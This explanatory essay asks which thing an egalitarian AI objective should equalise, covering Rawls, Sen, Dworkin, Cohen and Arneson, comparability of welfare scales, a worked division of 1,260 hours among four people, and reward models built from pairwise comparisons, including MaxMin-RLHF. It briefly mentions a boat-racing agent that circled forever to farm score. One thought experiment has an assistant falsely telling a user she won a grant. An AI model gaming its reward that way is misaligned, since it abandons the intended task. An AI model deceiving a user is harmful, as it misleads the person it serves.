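# Equality of Welfare, Resources, Capabilities or Opportunity as the Objective of an AI System

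## What an egalitarian objective has to specify

Egalitarianism is a family of views in political philosophy about how far, and in what respect, people's lives ought to be equal. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egalitarianism* distinguishes two claims that the word often blurs. The first is that all persons have equal moral standing, which someone who defends large fortunes can accept. The second is that when people's opportunities or outcomes are unequal in some important respect, there is a reason to reduce the inequality. Philosophers now mostly use the word for the second claim, which does not specify the respect in which inequality should be reduced.

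Anyone who builds an AI system to share out help, money or attention equally has to specify what should be equal. If people were all alike, any sensible choice would do, because equal incomes would bring equal comfort and equal mobility. Because people differ, one kind of equality excludes another. Manski (2025), in *What is the general Welfare?*, gives a medical example. If a treatment cures one group more often than another, a planner can equalise the rate of treatment or the rate of cure, but not both.

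In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls proposed judging people's shares by primary goods, which are all-purpose means such as liberties, opportunities, income and the social bases of self-respect. The economist Amartya Sen later put the question Rawls was answering in its current form, in a lecture at Stanford in May 1979 titled *Equality of What?* Sen (1979) criticized both Rawls's list and utility, the economists' measure of happiness or satisfied desire, and suggested looking at basic capabilities, meaning a person's ability to do certain basic things. In 1981 Ronald Dworkin published two articles, one against equality of welfare and one for equality of resources, among which he counted a person's own health and talents. Arneson (1989), in *Equality and Equal Opportunity for Welfare*, returned to welfare but asked only for an equal opportunity to obtain it. Cohen (1989), in *On the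 Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, credited Arneson with showing him where Cohen's own criticisms of Dworkin led, and argued for equal access to "advantage", which includes welfare but is broader.

Looking back after 25 years, Robeyns (2015), in *On G. A. Cohen's "On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice"*, finds Cohen's advantage and Sen's capabilities more alike than different. She says their followers are still divided partly because Cohen wanted equal access to advantage, while most capability theorists want everyone to have enough. This dispute is about how to distribute something, and philosophers can have it even if they agree completely about what should be distributed.

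### Currency, rule and population

The thing an egalitarian wants people to have equally is usually called the currency, a term from Cohen's title. A currency gives each person i a number, mᵢ, such as hours of help received or level of welfare. A distribution rule, W, ranks lists of these numbers, with one number per person in each list. The same currency can be combined with many rules. Sen makes this point at the end of his lecture, where he says a planner could equalise an index of basic capabilities, use it to give priority to the worst-off, or add it up as utilitarians add up utility.

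Two of Sen's examples show why it helps to separate the currency from the rule. In the first, a disabled man gets half as much utility from any level of income as a "pleasure-wizard" does. A planner who maximises the sum of utility gives the wizard more income, so the disabled man has less income as well as getting less utility from any given amount. The problem is the rule, because a planner who kept utility as the currency but gave priority to the person with the least of it would give the disabled man more. In the second, the disabled man is contented because he has a jolly disposition or low aspirations. His utility is now as high as anyone's, so no rule defined on utility will do much for him. Anyone who thinks his disability still gives him a claim has to change the currency.

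"Make them equal" singles out perfect equality but leaves all unequal distributions unranked. Sen uses three distributions between two people: (10, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 2). The sum rule, W = m₁ + … + mₙ, puts (10, 1) first and ties the other two at 5. Maximin, W = min(m₁, …, mₙ), makes the smallest share as large as possible, so it puts (3, 2) first and ties the others at 1. Leximin breaks maximin's ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on, so it ranks (10, 1) above (4, 1). A gap rule adds up the differences between every pair of people and ranks smaller totals higher, which gives the order (3, 2), (4, 1), (10, 1).

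Each rule has drawbacks. Sen complains that leximin ignores "how much" and "how many" questions, so a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweighs any loss to a billion others who are better off. He reports a proof that, given two regularity conditions standard in the field, even a priority limited to conflicts between exactly two people entails the full version. A pure gap rule is even odder, because it ranks (1, 1) above all three distributions in the example, though (1, 1) is worse for both people than (3, 2). Few egalitarians want that, so they usually treat equality as one value among several. Cohen, for example, asks that people be as equal as possible in the right currency, subject to whatever limits other values impose.

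Cohen's qualification also separates objections to fully equalising welfare from objections to choosing welfare as the thing to equalise. Equalising welfare might require officials to inquire into everyone's happiness. Cohen grants that this may be a good reason to stop short of full equality, but it is no evidence against choosing welfare. He takes a different view of the man who buys his food at an expensive shop because he can't be bothered to walk to the market. Making other people pay for that waste is itself unfair to them, so this objection does count against choosing welfare.

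An egalitarian objective must also specify who the n people in the list m₁ to mₙ are and what period the numbers cover. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (1999), in *Utilitarianism and the Theory of Justice*, measure well-being over a whole lifetime and note that decisions in one society affect people elsewhere and people not yet born. They leave out sentient animals only to keep the presentation simple. The choice of period alone can change the verdict. Suppose one person has 10 in January and 0 in February, and another has the reverse. They are unequal in each month but equal over the two months combined.

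How much it matters who is in the group depends on the rule. Under a sum, people unaffected by a decision don't change the comparison, because they add the same amount to both sides. Under a gap rule, they can change it. A gap rule prefers (4, 4) to (6, 5), but if a third person has 6 in either case, the gaps between each pair of people total 4 in the first case and 2 in the second, so the preference reverses. A system that narrows gaps among its registered users could therefore be widening them in the town where the users live.

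### The objective as a system would pursue it

Put together, these choices give a general form:

choose the policy π that maximises E[ W(m₁, …, mₙ) ]

A policy specifies the action the system takes in each situation it may meet. E stands for expected value, the average over the policy's possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The objective is the quantity the system maximises.

Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes reinforcement learning, which could be used to maximise such an objective. The system learns by trial and error to collect as much as possible of a numerical signal, the reward, which defines its goal. Designers can write the reward by hand or train a reward model to infer it from data about what people do or prefer. Either way, the reward is usually a proxy, a measurable quantity that the system optimises in place of the one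 its designers mean. In Gabriel's example, a system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles for ever, scoring highly but never finishing the race. An egalitarian objective can fail in this way in more places, because every mᵢ needs its own proxy, and a proxy that is accurate for one person may be very inaccurate for another.

Designers who learn the reward from data still face the philosophical question of what to align the system with. Gabriel argues that they must decide whose behaviour to learn from, and that people's existing choices may be mistaken. He also suspects that the form of the objective favours some moral theories. A machine built to maximise suits theories that tell agents to maximise, and it is less obvious how to build in rights that no total may override. Rawls, for instance, did not allow basic liberties to be traded for income. The natural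 way to build in such a priority is to constrain the policies that the system may consider, rather than to include it in W.

Placing the expected value outside W is also a decision, because the general form above then applies W to the distribution after chance has settled it. Suppose a coin toss will give one of two people 10 and the other 0, and the alternative gives each of them 4 for certain. Under maximin, the toss scores 0, because someone ends with nothing however the coin falls, and the certain plan scores 4. If maximin were applied instead to what each person can expect before the toss, the toss would score 5 and rank higher. Manski calls equality before the toss ex ante equal treatment and equality after it ex post equal treatment. He observes that democratic societies mostly insist on the ex post kind but accept some lotteries, such as those for jury service and the Vietnam-era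 American draft.

Blackorby and colleagues prove a version of a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If each person and the planner all rank uncertain prospects by expected utility, and the planner treats people alike and prefers whatever gives everyone a higher expectation, then the planner's rule must be the sum. A planner who uses maximin in the general form has to give up one of these conditions. In the coin toss, the planner gives up the last one by taking the certain plan even though both people expect more from the toss.

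### What each rule needs from the numbers

A formula can be applied to any numbers, whether or not they mean anything. An ordinal scale records only order, like finishing places in a race, so any relabelling that keeps the order carries the same information. A cardinal scale also records the relative size of differences, though its zero and unit are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Neither scale relates one person's numbers to another's. That requires interpersonal comparability, which has two main forms. If levels are comparable, it makes sense to say that one person is better off than another. If units are comparable, it makes sense to say that one person gains twice as much from a change as another loses, even if nobody can tell which of them is better off.

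The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines each form of comparability by the changes of scale that leave the information intact. If levels are comparable, an analyst may apply any order-preserving function to the numbers, as long as it is the same for everyone. If units are comparable, the analyst may multiply everyone's numbers by the same positive factor and then add a different constant for each person. Under full comparability, both the factor and the constant must be the same for everyone. A rule suits a given kind of information only if its verdicts stay the same under every permitted change.

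To illustrate the test, suppose plan A gives two people (4, 6) and plan B gives them (8, 3). The table shows which plan ranks higher under each rule as the scales change.

| Change of scale | Plan A | Plan B | Maximin | Gap rule | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 6) | (8, 3) | A (4 against 3) | A (2 against 5) | B (11 against 10) |
| Add 10 to the second person's numbers | (4, 16) | (8, 13) | B (8 against 4) | B (5 against 12) | B (21 against 20) |
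| Triple the second person's numbers | (4, 18) | (8, 9) | B (8 against 4) | B (1 against 14) | A (22 against 17) |
| Relabel 8 as 6.5 for everyone | (4, 6) | (6.5, 3) | A (4 against 3) | A (2 against 3.5) | A (10 against 9.5) |

Adding 10 to one person's scale leaves all units unchanged but destroys the comparison of levels. Both plans' sums rise by 10, so their ranking by sum stays the same, but their rankings by maximin and the gap rule change. Maximin therefore needs comparable levels. Relabelling 8 as 6.5 for everyone preserves every comparison of levels but changes the units. The ranking by maximin stays the same and the ranking by sum reverses, so a sum needs comparable units.

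The gap rule needs both levels and units. Levels are needed to locate a gap and identify who is on the lower side of it, and units are needed to measure its size. Its ranking of the plans survives the relabelling in the table only because plan A's two levels both fall between plan B's. Relabelling can reverse other comparisons. For example, the gap between levels 1 and 3 is larger than the gap between 8 and 9, but relabelling 9 as 20 makes the second gap larger. Rules that use proportions also need a meaningful zero, since "twice as well off" has no meaning without one.

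A designer cannot avoid comparing people if the rule for combining their rankings is to meet five modest conditions. The rule must handle every possible set of individual rankings, produce a complete and consistent overall ranking, follow unanimous preference, rank any two options only by how people rank those two, and let no single person dictate the result. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem shows that, with three or more options, no rule can meet all five using only each person's own ranking. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cardinal scales do not solve the problem without comparisons between people.

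Even with full comparability, few rules are possible. The same entry gives a theorem of Robert Deschamps and Louis Gevers, which strengthens the unanimity condition and adds three more: the rule treats people alike, it does not always defer to the person who will be best off whichever option is chosen, and people who are indifferent between all the options have no influence on the ranking. The only rules that meet these conditions are leximin and rules that rank options by the sum, except possibly when sums are tied. Gap rules violate the last condition, as the example of the person fixed at 6 showed. A designer can still penalise gaps, but must accept that people who are indifferent between all the options will influence the ranking.

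Maximin requires more information when outcomes are uncertain. Suppose one policy leaves the worst-off person at 4 for certain, and another leaves that person at 0 or 9 with equal probability. The expected minimum is 4 under the first policy and 4.5 under the second, so a system that maximises the expected minimum prefers the second. Taking the square root of everybody's numbers preserves all comparisons of level, but it changes the expected minimums to 2 and 1.5, so the system now prefers the first. Comparable levels are enough for a maximin planner who knows what each policy will bring about, but a system that maximises an expected value also needs a cardinal scale common to everyone.

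A change in the welfare scale can be mistaken for a change in welfare, which matters for a system whose measurements come from a model that its makers retrain. Morreau and Weymark (2016), in *Measurement Scales and Welfarist Social Choice*, point out that the standard framework cannot distinguish the two. In their example, a planner prefers the option with the larger sum of welfare, but puts the worst-off first whenever someone drops below a set threshold. Two people have (40, 70) under one option and (50, 50) under another, so the planner prefers the first. Then everyone's welfare falls by half, to (20, 35) and (25, 25), which puts someone below the threshold, and the planner switches to the second. If the unit of measurement is then halved, the figures read (40, 70) and (50, 50) again, and a planner who sees only the figures switches back, although the people are still as badly off. Morreau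 and Weymark's remedy is to make the scale an explicit input to the rule. This seems to be the least a designer should do for any objective with a threshold.

Some currencies are easier to compare across people than others. Hours of help can be counted the same way for everyone, but pleasure is harder to compare because each person has only their own experience to go by. Satisfied preferences can be put on a common scale by setting everyone's best outcome at the top and worst at the bottom. According to the encyclopedia, though, the result may be unfair, because it would count a person with modest tastes who eats cheap food as level with someone whom only caviar satisfies. Comparisons of resources, primary goods or functionings (the things a person actually does or is, such as being nourished or getting about) look less troubling, but they require a hard judgement about how to weight the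 items on a list. Sen concedes that combining several capabilities into one index is a serious problem, that Rawls's list has the same problem, and that the weights will depend on the culture.

### Four people and 1,260 hours

A case-implication critique, in Sen's term, tests a principle by working out what it requires in a particular case. Comparing the candidate currencies this way needs a case in which equalizing different currencies requires different divisions of the resource. In the following invented case, the resource is help, and an AI system has 1,260 hours of it a month to divide among Ana, Ben, Cleo and Dev. Each person has two conversion rates, one for the welfare they get from an hour of help and one for the functioning.

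| Person | Welfare per hour | Functioning per hour | Circumstances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | No special circumstances |
| Ben | 1 | 1/2 | Has an impairment; cheerful by temperament |
| Cleo | 1/2 | 1 | Has cultivated an expensive taste |
| Dev | 2 | 1 | Has adapted to long deprivation |

Ben is Sen's contented disabled man. He needs two hours of help to do what Ana does with one, but his good humour makes up the difference in welfare, so a system that measured only welfare could not distinguish him from Ana. An hour of help improves Cleo's functioning as much as Ana's but her welfare only half as much, because she has acquired a preference that takes more resources to satisfy. Dev has learned to expect little, and an hour of help pleases him twice as much as it pleases Ana while enabling him to do no more. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Martha Nussbaum's examples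 of women who, like Dev, had adjusted to deprivation and reported about as much satisfaction as women who were objectively less deprived.

The numbers depend on the assumptions that each rate stays constant however many hours a person receives, that no hours means no welfare and no functioning, and that a unit of either means the same for all four people. Together these amount to full comparability with a common zero, which is more than any of the rules above requires and far more than a real system could expect to know at the outset. The population is these four people and the period is one month. The table leaves out one relevant fact, which is that Cleo helped form her taste, while Ben did not choose his impairment and Dev did not choose his deprivation.

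## Welfare: the case for equalising it and the case against

Welfare means how well a person's life goes for that person. Cohen begins his survey with it because he finds it the most naive answer to the question of what to equalise. Dworkin (1981), in *What Is Equality?*, defines equality of welfare as transferring resources between people until no further transfer would leave them more equal in welfare. He gives the example of a wealthy man drawing up a will for five children: one who is blind, a playboy with expensive tastes, one who wants to go into politics, a poet with humble needs, and a sculptor who works in costly materials. If the father wants his children to have equal welfare, he must allow for these differences and will leave them unequal sums, but if he wants them to have equal resources, he may well divide the money equally.

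The case for equalising welfare starts from the idea that money matters because of what it does for people. Dworkin, who goes on to reject equality of welfare, observes that economists adopted the concept of welfare to describe what is fundamental in life, and that they value resources by the welfare they produce. Equalising bank balances regardless of how the money affects people's lives seems to mistake the means for the end. Sen makes much the same charge, which he calls fetishism, against Rawls's primary goods. The argument also explains why a blind child should inherit more than an equal share, since blindness makes it more expensive to live equally well.

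So far this is only an argument for looking past resources, and Sen uses it to argue for capabilities. An example of Cohen's points to welfare in particular. A man can move his arms more easily than most people, but doing so causes severe pain afterwards, which only an expensive medicine can prevent. Cohen is sure that egalitarians would pay for the medicine. They could say that the man lacks the ability to move his arms without pain, but Cohen thinks this merely restates a claim about welfare.

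### Equal welfare for the four people

In the example of the 1,260 hours, a person who gets r units of welfare from each hour needs w/r hours to reach level w. The four people's needs must add up to the hours available:

w (1 + 1 + 2 + 1/2) = 4.5w = 1,260, so w = 280

| Person | Hours | Welfare | Functioning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 280 | 280 | 280 |
| Ben | 280 | 280 | 140 |
| Cleo | 560 | 280 | 560 |
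| Dev | 140 | 280 | 140 |

Maximin selects the same division, because any other leaves somebody below 280 units of welfare. A system that maximised the sum would give Dev all 1,260 hours, producing 2,520 units, compared with 1,120 under the equal division.

Equalising welfare gives Cleo four times as many hours as Dev. She gets the most because she cultivated an expensive taste, and he gets the least because he learned through long deprivation to be pleased with little. Ben gets as many hours as Ana but achieves only half her functioning.

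### Success theories

Dworkin asks whether equal welfare would be desirable if a society could achieve it. His case against it therefore does not depend on the difficulty of measuring welfare, though he accepts that comparisons would be rough and sometimes indeterminate. He also does not need to settle what welfare is. If there are good political reasons against making people equal in success, for example, those reasons hold even if well-being consists in success.

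Ronald Dworkin sorts theories of welfare into three classes. Success theories measure welfare by how far people fulfil their preferences, goals and ambitions. Conscious-state theories measure it by the quality of experience, and objective theories by standards that do not depend wholly on the person's own view.

The widest success theory counts every preference, including political preferences about how much other people should have. A racist who resents black people having as much as he does would then be due extra goods to make up for his disappointment. Selfish people would also get more than benevolent ones, because relieving poverty fulfils a preference that only the benevolent have. In a society where everyone believes in caste, a poor man who thinks he ought to have less would count as fully successful with less. Cohen agrees that offensive pleasures defeat equality of welfare in its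 plain form, but suggests that a welfarist could retreat to equality of inoffensive welfare. The retreat is reasonable, but it needs a standard of offensiveness that does not come from welfare.

Dworkin next excludes impersonal preferences, which concern things other than anyone's life or situation. In his example, Charles cares above all that no species should die out, and the government builds a dam that destroys one. Only a vast payment, which Charles could spend on lobbying against further extinctions, would bring him back to the average level of fulfilled preferences. Dworkin thinks Charles is entitled to a vote and a hearing, and perhaps to some weight in the decision about the dam, but not to the payment.

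That leaves preferences about one's own life. Relative success is the degree to which a person achieves the goals they set themselves. One person with limited talents chooses modest goals because it matters to them to succeed at something, while another chooses nearly impossible goals because the challenge gives life its meaning. Equalising relative success would presumably require giving far more resources to the second. But people disagree about how much relative success matters. Some would rather be a brilliant lawyer than a merely good artist, while others would rather be the artist. Equalising relative success therefore equalises something that some people hardly value, while producing inequality in what they value more. This damages the original argument for equalising welfare, which was that welfare is what matters fundamentally to everyone.

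Overall success is a person's own judgement of how valuable their life is as a whole. Dworkin imagines Jack and Jill, who have the same resources, similar health and careers, and about the same day-to-day enjoyment. Jack thinks any busy, engaged life is full of value, while Jill thinks most such lives are failures, so he rates his life highly and she rates hers low. Dworkin doesn't think this justifies taking resources from Jack to give to Jill, because their lives are much alike and the difference is in their beliefs about value.

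Asking people to compare their lives with a fixed point does not settle who is worse off. Suppose Jack puts his life 50 points above the worst he can imagine and 50 below the best, while Jill puts hers 5 above and 5 below. Jill is worse off if the planner measures up from the worst life, but Jack is worse off if the planner measures down from the best. If the planner sets everyone's worst life at 0 and best at 1, they tie at one half. The same beliefs can therefore support a transfer in either direction, or no transfer, depending on the scale the planner chooses.

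### The argument from reasonable regret

Dworkin thinks one comparison of overall success does bear on distribution, but that a welfarist cannot use it. His argument has four premises.

1. A comparison of overall success matters for distribution only if it measures how much people can reasonably regret not having or not having done.
2. What people can reasonably regret depends on the resources they are entitled to. Nobody can reasonably regret lacking Methuselah's lifespan or an unfairly large fortune, but anyone can reasonably regret lacking a fair share.
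3. Equality of overall success cannot itself define a fair share.
4. If another theory defines it, equalising overall success will give some people more than that theory says is fair and others less.

He concludes that equality of overall success cannot be the basic principle of fair distribution.

Dworkin defends the third premise with a regress argument. Suppose a fair share is whatever would leave everybody with equal reasonable regret. To work out how much he can reasonably regret, Jack has to compare his present life with the life he would lead on his fair share. He can try imagining an extra million dollars. But to know whether that is his fair share, he must know how much he could reasonably regret if he had it, and for that he needs a further baseline, perhaps two million, and so on.

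The problem also appears if the definition is written as an equation. For any proposed distribution f, a person's regret is the value of the life they would lead under f minus the value of the life they lead now. We test f by putting it into effect and checking whether everyone's regret is equal. It always is, because the two lives are then the same and everyone's regret is zero. Even a distribution that gave Jack everything would pass, so the definition rules nothing out and the third premise looks secure.

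Dworkin considers a reply to the fourth premise. A planner could use an equal division of resources only as a measuring point, see how far each life falls short of the best that person could lead on an equal share, and then transfer resources unequally to even out the shortfalls. Dworkin answers that if Jack is entitled to an equal share, he can complain when the planner takes part of it. The planner might deny that anyone is entitled to an equal share and treat it, like sea level, as a convenient place to measure from. But the planner would then lose the reason for preferring regret to Jack's fantasies, which was that regret measured a shortfall from what he ought to have had.

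The argument depends most on its first premise, which Dworkin supports mainly by eliminating alternatives. He admits he cannot prove that nobody will invent a better measure. Cohen does not challenge the premises about regret and fair shares but denies that they favour resources. He says the required theory of fair shares could be that shares are fair when they give people equal opportunity for welfare. Nothing in Dworkin's argument excludes this, but opportunity for *overall success* would need the regret baseline again, so the welfarist would have to measure opportunities by enjoyment or fulfilled preferences instead. The argument therefore counts strongly against the overall-success theory of welfare but does not refute the others.

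### Enjoyment and objective goods

Dworkin uses "enjoyment" broadly, for any conscious state that people might want for its own sake, including those that "pleasure" describes badly, such as the experience of a harrowing play. His objection to equalising enjoyment resembles his objection to equalising relative success. Two scholars may both value creative work, yet one will sacrifice more enjoyment for it than the other. A poet may write in constant misery and still think that any happier life would have been a failure. A planner who makes such people equal in enjoyment may make them unequal in what they care about more.

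A hedonist, who thinks that only experience makes a life go well or badly, can answer that the poet is mistaken. This position is consistent, but it abandons the claim that equalising welfare makes people equal in what they themselves find fundamental. An AI system acting on it would have to override the poet's judgment about their own life.

An objective theory overrules people more openly. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) says that objective lists commonly include knowledge, achievement, friendship, moral virtue and aesthetic appreciation, sometimes alongside pleasure and fulfilled preferences. Such a theory avoids the trouble with Jack and Jill, since similar lives get similar scores whatever the people living them believe. But somebody must choose the items and their weights. And if the score measures how far a life falls short of what it should have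 been, an outside judge needs a prior idea of a fair share just as much as Jill does. Cohen sets these theories aside because, he says, most philosophers would count them as alternatives to welfare. The boundary is thin, since a list made up of being nourished, sheltered and able to get about would be a list of functionings.

### Expensive tastes

Dworkin's main example of someone with expensive tastes is Louis, who has trained himself to want ancient claret and plovers' eggs and cannot reach an ordinary level of welfare without them. Equality of welfare requires other people to help pay for them. By that standard, Louis is in the same position as the blind child in the will, because each needs more money than other people to reach the same level of welfare. Anyone who would give extra money to the child but not to Louis must have a reason other than their welfare.

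When welfare is equalised, everyone shares the loss caused by Cleo's new taste. With an ordinary taste and a rate of 1, she would have had 360 hours, and everyone's welfare would have been 1,260/3.5 = 360. Her new taste lowers everyone's welfare to 280 and moves 200 hours to her, 80 each from Ana and Ben and 40 from Dev. Without this transfer, her welfare would have fallen to 180 and no one else's would have changed. In a large population, the transfer would make Cleo's own loss almost too small to notice.

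*Choosing Expensive Tastes* (Kaplow 2006) points out that deliberately choosing such a taste is irrational on its face, and asks whether the worry about it is warranted. Cleo ends up 80 units worse off even with compensation, which partly supports Kaplow's point. She would need a motive that her welfare score does not reflect, such as wanting to be someone who can appreciate fine things. Still, even if cases like Louis's are rare and compensating him is therefore a small expense, that does not make his claim fair, so the objection in principle remains.

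The welfarist's better reply is that many expensive tastes are nobody's fault. Some people feel the cold badly and need heavier sweaters and more fuel to be as comfortable as their neighbours. Cohen notes that this is an expensive taste in Dworkin's sense, though they never chose it. He adds that such people usually regret the price of satisfying the taste rather than the taste itself. Arneson gives the example of two poor tribes that receive the same subsidy. One uses peyote in its ceremonies, and the other uses a drink made from a different cactus. If the price of peyote rises sharply, the first tribe can ask for a larger subsidy without disowning its religion.

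Arneson also distinguishes two meanings of the claim that we are responsible for our preferences. If it means that our preferences arose entirely from factors within our control, it is false of everyone. If it means that we could change our preferences now, at some sacrifice, it may be true, but it does not rule out all compensation, because people may still need extra resources to reach the same satisfaction as others even after taking suitable steps to adapt.

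These replies answer a blanket refusal to compensate people for expensive tastes, but they do not justify equality of welfare as first defined. Arneson and Cohen both abandon that version and propose compensating people only for shortfalls they are not responsible for. It has proved difficult to determine which shortfalls those are. Knight (2009) reports that Cohen later came to think some chosen tastes deserve compensation too, and argues that Cohen's revised position is either arbitrary or close to equality of welfare again. According to *Welfare Luck Egalitarianism and Expensive Tastes* (2015), Dworkin has argued that the welfarists' revision amounts to ordinary equality of welfare unless it relies on a faulty account of luck.

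### Adaptive preferences

Upbringing can change how much people need to be satisfied. Prospect's *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of a later book by Dworkin, cites Sen's observation that men generally learn to expect more from life than women do. Men then need more resources to reach a given level of satisfaction, so a policy of equal satisfaction would favour the people who had been led to expect more.

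An adaptive preference is one that has shrunk to fit poor circumstances. Dev's preferences are adaptive, which is why he gets only 140 hours. Sen's contented disabled man raises the same difficulty. Sen adds that the man might be content for religious reasons, because he expects a reward in the afterlife or cheerfully accepts his impairment as a just penalty for misdeeds in a past life.

Welfarists can reply that present contentment is the wrong thing to measure. Arneson counts only the self-interested preferences a person would have after thinking calmly and thoroughly, with full relevant information and no errors of reasoning. If Dev understood what more help could do for him, he might want more, and each hour would satisfy a smaller part of what he wanted. If this correction halved his rate to 1, the common level would become 1,260/5 = 252, and Dev's share would rise from 140 hours to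 252, the same as Ana's.

The correction is less secure than this result suggests. Arneson distinguishes first-best preferences, which people would have if ideal reflection could reshape their desires without difficulty, from second-best preferences, which take into account how strongly their actual desires resist change. A man who would ideally prefer Shelley's poetry may be so attached to cheap thrills that jug wine is the better birthday present. Arneson uses second-best preferences to compare people's opportunities for welfare. That is sensible for presents, but if Dev's low expectations are equally entrenched, his second-best preferences will include them and he may be back at 140 hours.

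Dev might also know all about a better life and still not want it. To discount his preference anyway, a planner needs a view about which circumstances distort preferences. Arneson concedes in a note that his approach seems to require an account of healthy preference formation that is not itself based on preferences, and that this may bring in a perfectionist element, meaning a standard of what is good for people whatever they want. The reply to Sen is workable, but it makes the theory partly objective.

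Correcting preferences does nothing for Ben. He is cheerful by temperament, and his cheerfulness comes neither from a mistake about his situation nor from adapting to deprivation. Full information would change neither his welfare nor his difficulty in getting things done. Cohen makes the same point about Tiny Tim, Dickens's disabled boy, who is happy and likely to remain so. Egalitarians would still put him on the list for a free wheelchair. In cases like these, Sen's objection holds however preferences are corrected, and what is missing can be counted only under an objective theory that includes functioning.

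### How the objective changes with the theory

A designer who wants to "equalise welfare" must first choose a theory of welfare, because the number mᵢ depends on it. The table shows how the same 1,260 hours are divided under three theories, rounded to the nearest hour. The first treats welfare as enjoyment and uses the original rates. The second lowers Dev's rate to 1, as above. The third scores each life by the average of its enjoyment and functioning, assuming that their units are comparable.

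| Theory of welfare | Ana | Ben | Cleo | Dev |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | 280 | 280 | 560 | 140 |
| Preferences corrected for deprivation | 252 | 252 | 504 | 252 |
| Objective list, half enjoyment and half functioning | 291 | 388 | 388 | 194 |

Dev gains most from the correction to preferences, and Ben from the objective list. Cleo always gets the most, though she ties with Ben on the list. These differences would remain even if a system could estimate every rate perfectly from people's choices and reports.

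A single event can also count as a gain under one theory of welfare but not another. In Cohen's sense, a preference is satisfied when the world is as the person wants it to be, whether or not the person knows it. If an assistant falsely tells Ana that she has won a grant, her enjoyment rises but her preference for the grant remains unsatisfied. If she has won it and nobody tells her, her preference is satisfied but her enjoyment does not rise.

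The choice of theory matters even more if the population includes artificial minds whose interests count morally, a possibility Shulman and Bostrom consider. They use "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. On a theory of enjoyment, it might be a mind built for intense and lasting pleasure. On a preference theory, it could be a mind whose only desire is that at least fourteen stars exist, and on an objective-list theory, one with superhuman knowledge or virtue. A planner maximising total welfare would favour whichever of these minds gained most from each extra unit of resources. Under equal welfare, the mind that cared only about the stars would need almost nothing, because its one preference is already satisfied.

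## Measuring welfare from comparisons and self-reports

A system needs numbers for welfare as well as a theory of it. Developers of language models mostly get their numbers from comparisons, in which a person sees two responses to the same prompt and picks the better one. Researchers who study happiness mostly ask people to rate their own lives on a scale. Either method can show what makes one person's life go better. But an egalitarian objective also requires comparing welfare between people, and for that both methods rely on assumptions that the answers cannot confirm.

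### What comparisons identify

Most work with comparisons uses a model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Each option a has a reward rᵢ(a) for person i, and the person's choices are partly random:

P(i prefers a to b) = σ(rᵢ(a) − rᵢ(b)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ)

If two options have the same reward, the person picks each half the time. A difference of 1 raises the chance of picking the option with the higher reward to 73%, and a difference of 3 raises it to 95%. Developers fit the rewards by choosing the values that make the observed choices most probable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual way of training language models on people's judgements, then trains the model to produce responses with high fitted rewards. It also penalizes the model for drifting too far from the original.

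Only differences between rewards appear in the formula, so adding a constant cᵢ to all of a person's rewards changes none of the predicted choices. The constant is therefore not identified, meaning that no amount of data of this kind could determine it. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) observe in *Distortion of AI Alignment* that someone who answered the same questions over and over would reveal their utilities only up to an added constant.

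The unit is also a problem. Suppose person i gets welfare wᵢ(a) from option a, and the randomness of their choices has size sᵢ, so that they prefer a to b with probability σ((wᵢ(a) − wᵢ(b))/sᵢ). The fitted reward is then

rᵢ(a) = wᵢ(a)/sᵢ + cᵢ

If one person has twice as much at stake as another and twice as much noise in their choices, both choose each option equally often, so the fitted reward measures each person's welfare in units of their own choice noise. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (Whitfill and Slocum, 2025) shows how this unit can mislead. Nearly everyone prefers a response without an obvious spelling mistake to the same response with one, and nearly everyone prefers accurate health information to dangerously wrong advice. The choice frequencies are about the same, so the model treats the two improvements as equally large.

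Most researchers make units of reward comparable across people by assuming that everyone's choices are equally noisy. This still doesn't identify the levels of reward, which maximin needs in order to find who is worst off. Suppose one policy gives groups A and B rewards of (2, 3) and another gives them (4, 1). Maximin picks the first policy, because its smaller reward is 2 and the other's is 1. Adding 5 to all of group B's rewards doesn't change any predicted comparison, but the policies now give (2, 8) and (4, 6), so maximin picks the second. Collecting more comparisons can't settle which choice is right.

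Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove a general version of this. They look for rules that combine the rewards of different types of user and rank responses the same way under every set of rewards that fits the preference data. Under weak conditions, only weighted sums (plus a constant) do this, which rules out maximin and Nash welfare (the product of people's rewards). They recommend the plain average because any other weights would need a justification. Their result assumes that everyone's choices are equally noisy, though. If noise differs, averaging the fitted rewards weights each person's welfare by 1/sᵢ, so people who choose more decisively count for more.

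### MaxMin-RLHF

Before this result, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) made an early attempt to train a language model on an egalitarian objective in *MaxMin-RLHF*. They were worried about minorities, because a single reward model fitted to everyone's comparisons averages groups' preferences in proportion to how much data each group supplies. They prove that the resulting loss to a group has a lower bound, which rises as the group's share of the data shrinks and as its preferences become more distinctive. They also tested the effect using GPT-4 in place of human annotators. One group wanted answers that a primary-school pupil could follow, and the other wanted answers that only a PhD student in the field could understand. With equal numbers in each group, a single reward model predicted the second group's choices with 70% accuracy. When the first group outnumbered the second ten to one,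 accuracy fell to 42%, which is worse than guessing.

The method has two stages. The first sorts annotators into a fixed number of groups without using group labels. It assigns each annotator to the reward model that makes their choices most probable, refits each reward model to its assigned annotators, and repeats until the groups stop changing. The second stage trains the language model. Each step calculates every group's expected reward under the current policy and updates the policy to raise the lowest one, again with a penalty for drift.

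Chakraborty and colleagues trained Tulu2-7B, a small open language model, and had GPT-4 compare its answers with those of the untrained version. The model trained with their method won 57.5% of comparisons by the majority's standard and 60% by the minority's. A model trained on a single reward, using data with ten majority examples for every minority example, won 55% and 45%.

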